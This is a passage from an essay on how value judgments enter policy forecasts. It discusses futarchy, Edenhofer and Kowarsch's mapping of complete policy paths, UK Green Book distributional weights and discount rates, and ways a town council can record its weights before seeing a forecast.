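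Futarchy also depends heavily on the measure. If the council forgets to include taxi drivers' incomes, the market will favour plans that ruin the drivers whenever those plans raise the measure in other ways. Representatives could correct the measure later, but the taxi firm may have closed by then.

### Comparing several complete plans

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who helped lead the IPCC's work on reducing emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch doubt that people can settle their values before they look at the options. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), they argue that goals and means depend on each other, an idea they take from the philosopher John Dewey. Someone might support a strict climate target until she learns how much farmland it would require for energy crops. She might then relax the target or look for another way of reaching it.

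They therefore want advisers to map several complete policy paths, each with its goals, its means and its likely side effects. Politicians and the public compare the paths, change their goals if they want to, and ask for new maps. For the town, a simple map might look like this:

| Path | What it puts first | Forecast | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night bus for everyone | A way home for anyone out late | 600 riders, $36,500 lost a year | Noise, and lost fares for taxi drivers |
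| Shuttle for hospital staff | Night workers | 40 riders, $29,200 lost a year | Nothing for students or bar staff |
| No service | Taxpayers | No riders and no cost | Nurses still have no bus home |

The values are easier to see here than in a single recommendation. A councillor who likes the shuttle can ask why it costs $2 a trip after fares when the bus costs about 17 cents. She may then reconsider how much she wants to limit the service to nurses.

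The UK government requires something similar but narrower. Analysts compare several options, including carrying on as before, and the recommended summary table shows the effects that have no price next to those that do. It also shows who gains and who loses. Analysts may count money as worth more to poorer people, but then they have to show the results without that adjustment too. Under the official formula, the weight for a group is

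(national median income / the group's median income)<sup>1.3</sup>.

For a group with half the national median income, the weight is about 2.5, so a gain of £100 counts as roughly £250. Someone who rejects the weighting can read the unweighted figure. However, analysts have to drop any option that doesn't meet the objectives already chosen, except the option of carrying on as before. The table therefore compares ways of reaching a goal, while Edenhofer and Kowarsch want to compare goals as well.

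The main difficulty with their proposal is deciding who chooses the paths. Advisers can map only a few, and they could make their favourite look moderate by placing it between two extremes. Politicians may also interfere with the map. In 2014, before approving the summary of the IPCC report that Edenhofer had co-chaired, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures showed past emissions, but they had obvious implications for who should pay for cuts.

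### Disclosing values or choosing them

None of these procedures removes value judgments from the predictions. People still choose which futures to test, what to include in the score and which paths to map. The philosophers who followed Rudner found such choices throughout ordinary research, and some critics conclude that trying to keep facts and values apart is a mistake.

This objection is strong against a forecaster who claims to be neutral, but much weaker against a council that wants to know which judgments it is relying on. The treasurer can't have a forecast free of all value judgments, but he can find out that the forecast would be 600 instead of 700 if the program weighed errors differently. Experts can help in the way the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1947, by working out what follows from various value judgments, whether or not they share them, and leaving the choice to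 society. Manski observes that in practice economists often choose the values themselves, based on a mixture of guesses about what society wants, studies of people's preferences and what makes the mathematics manageable.

Forecasters can easily disclose the values they used, but "We minimised the squared error" will mean nothing to most councillors. Disclosure helps only if the staff also report what a different choice would have led to. Even then, the council may simply accept the default.

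The council could instead make the choice itself. It can't vote on every assumption, but its staff could bring it the few that move the forecast past 650. A national government can make such a choice once for many plans. The UK government sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and a lower rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health. A benefit of £1,000 in 30 years is worth £356 today at the first rate and £640 at the second. Because the rates are the same for every department, nobody can pick one to justify a favourite project. After several people and organisations raised concerns about the approach, the Treasury commissioned an independent review, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book discount rate review 2026* (2026). The review opens the discount rate to public argument, although experts and ministers still decide it and voters have at most an indirect say.

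If councillors choose their weights after seeing the forecast, they can pick weights that favour the result they want. They may also change their priorities without noticing, as the participants in Green and Chen's experiment seem to have done. Both are reasons to choose the weights first. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch have a good argument for waiting, and Mann also thought that people ought to learn from a debate.

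Each councillor could write down her weights before seeing the program's forecast, and change them afterwards if she gave a reason. Mann suggested that participants could give a quick overall score before the detailed one, so that they could compare the two. If several councillors gave fares more weight after reading a forecast of fares, they could see this in the record and consider whether they had learned something or had only focused on the number in front of them.
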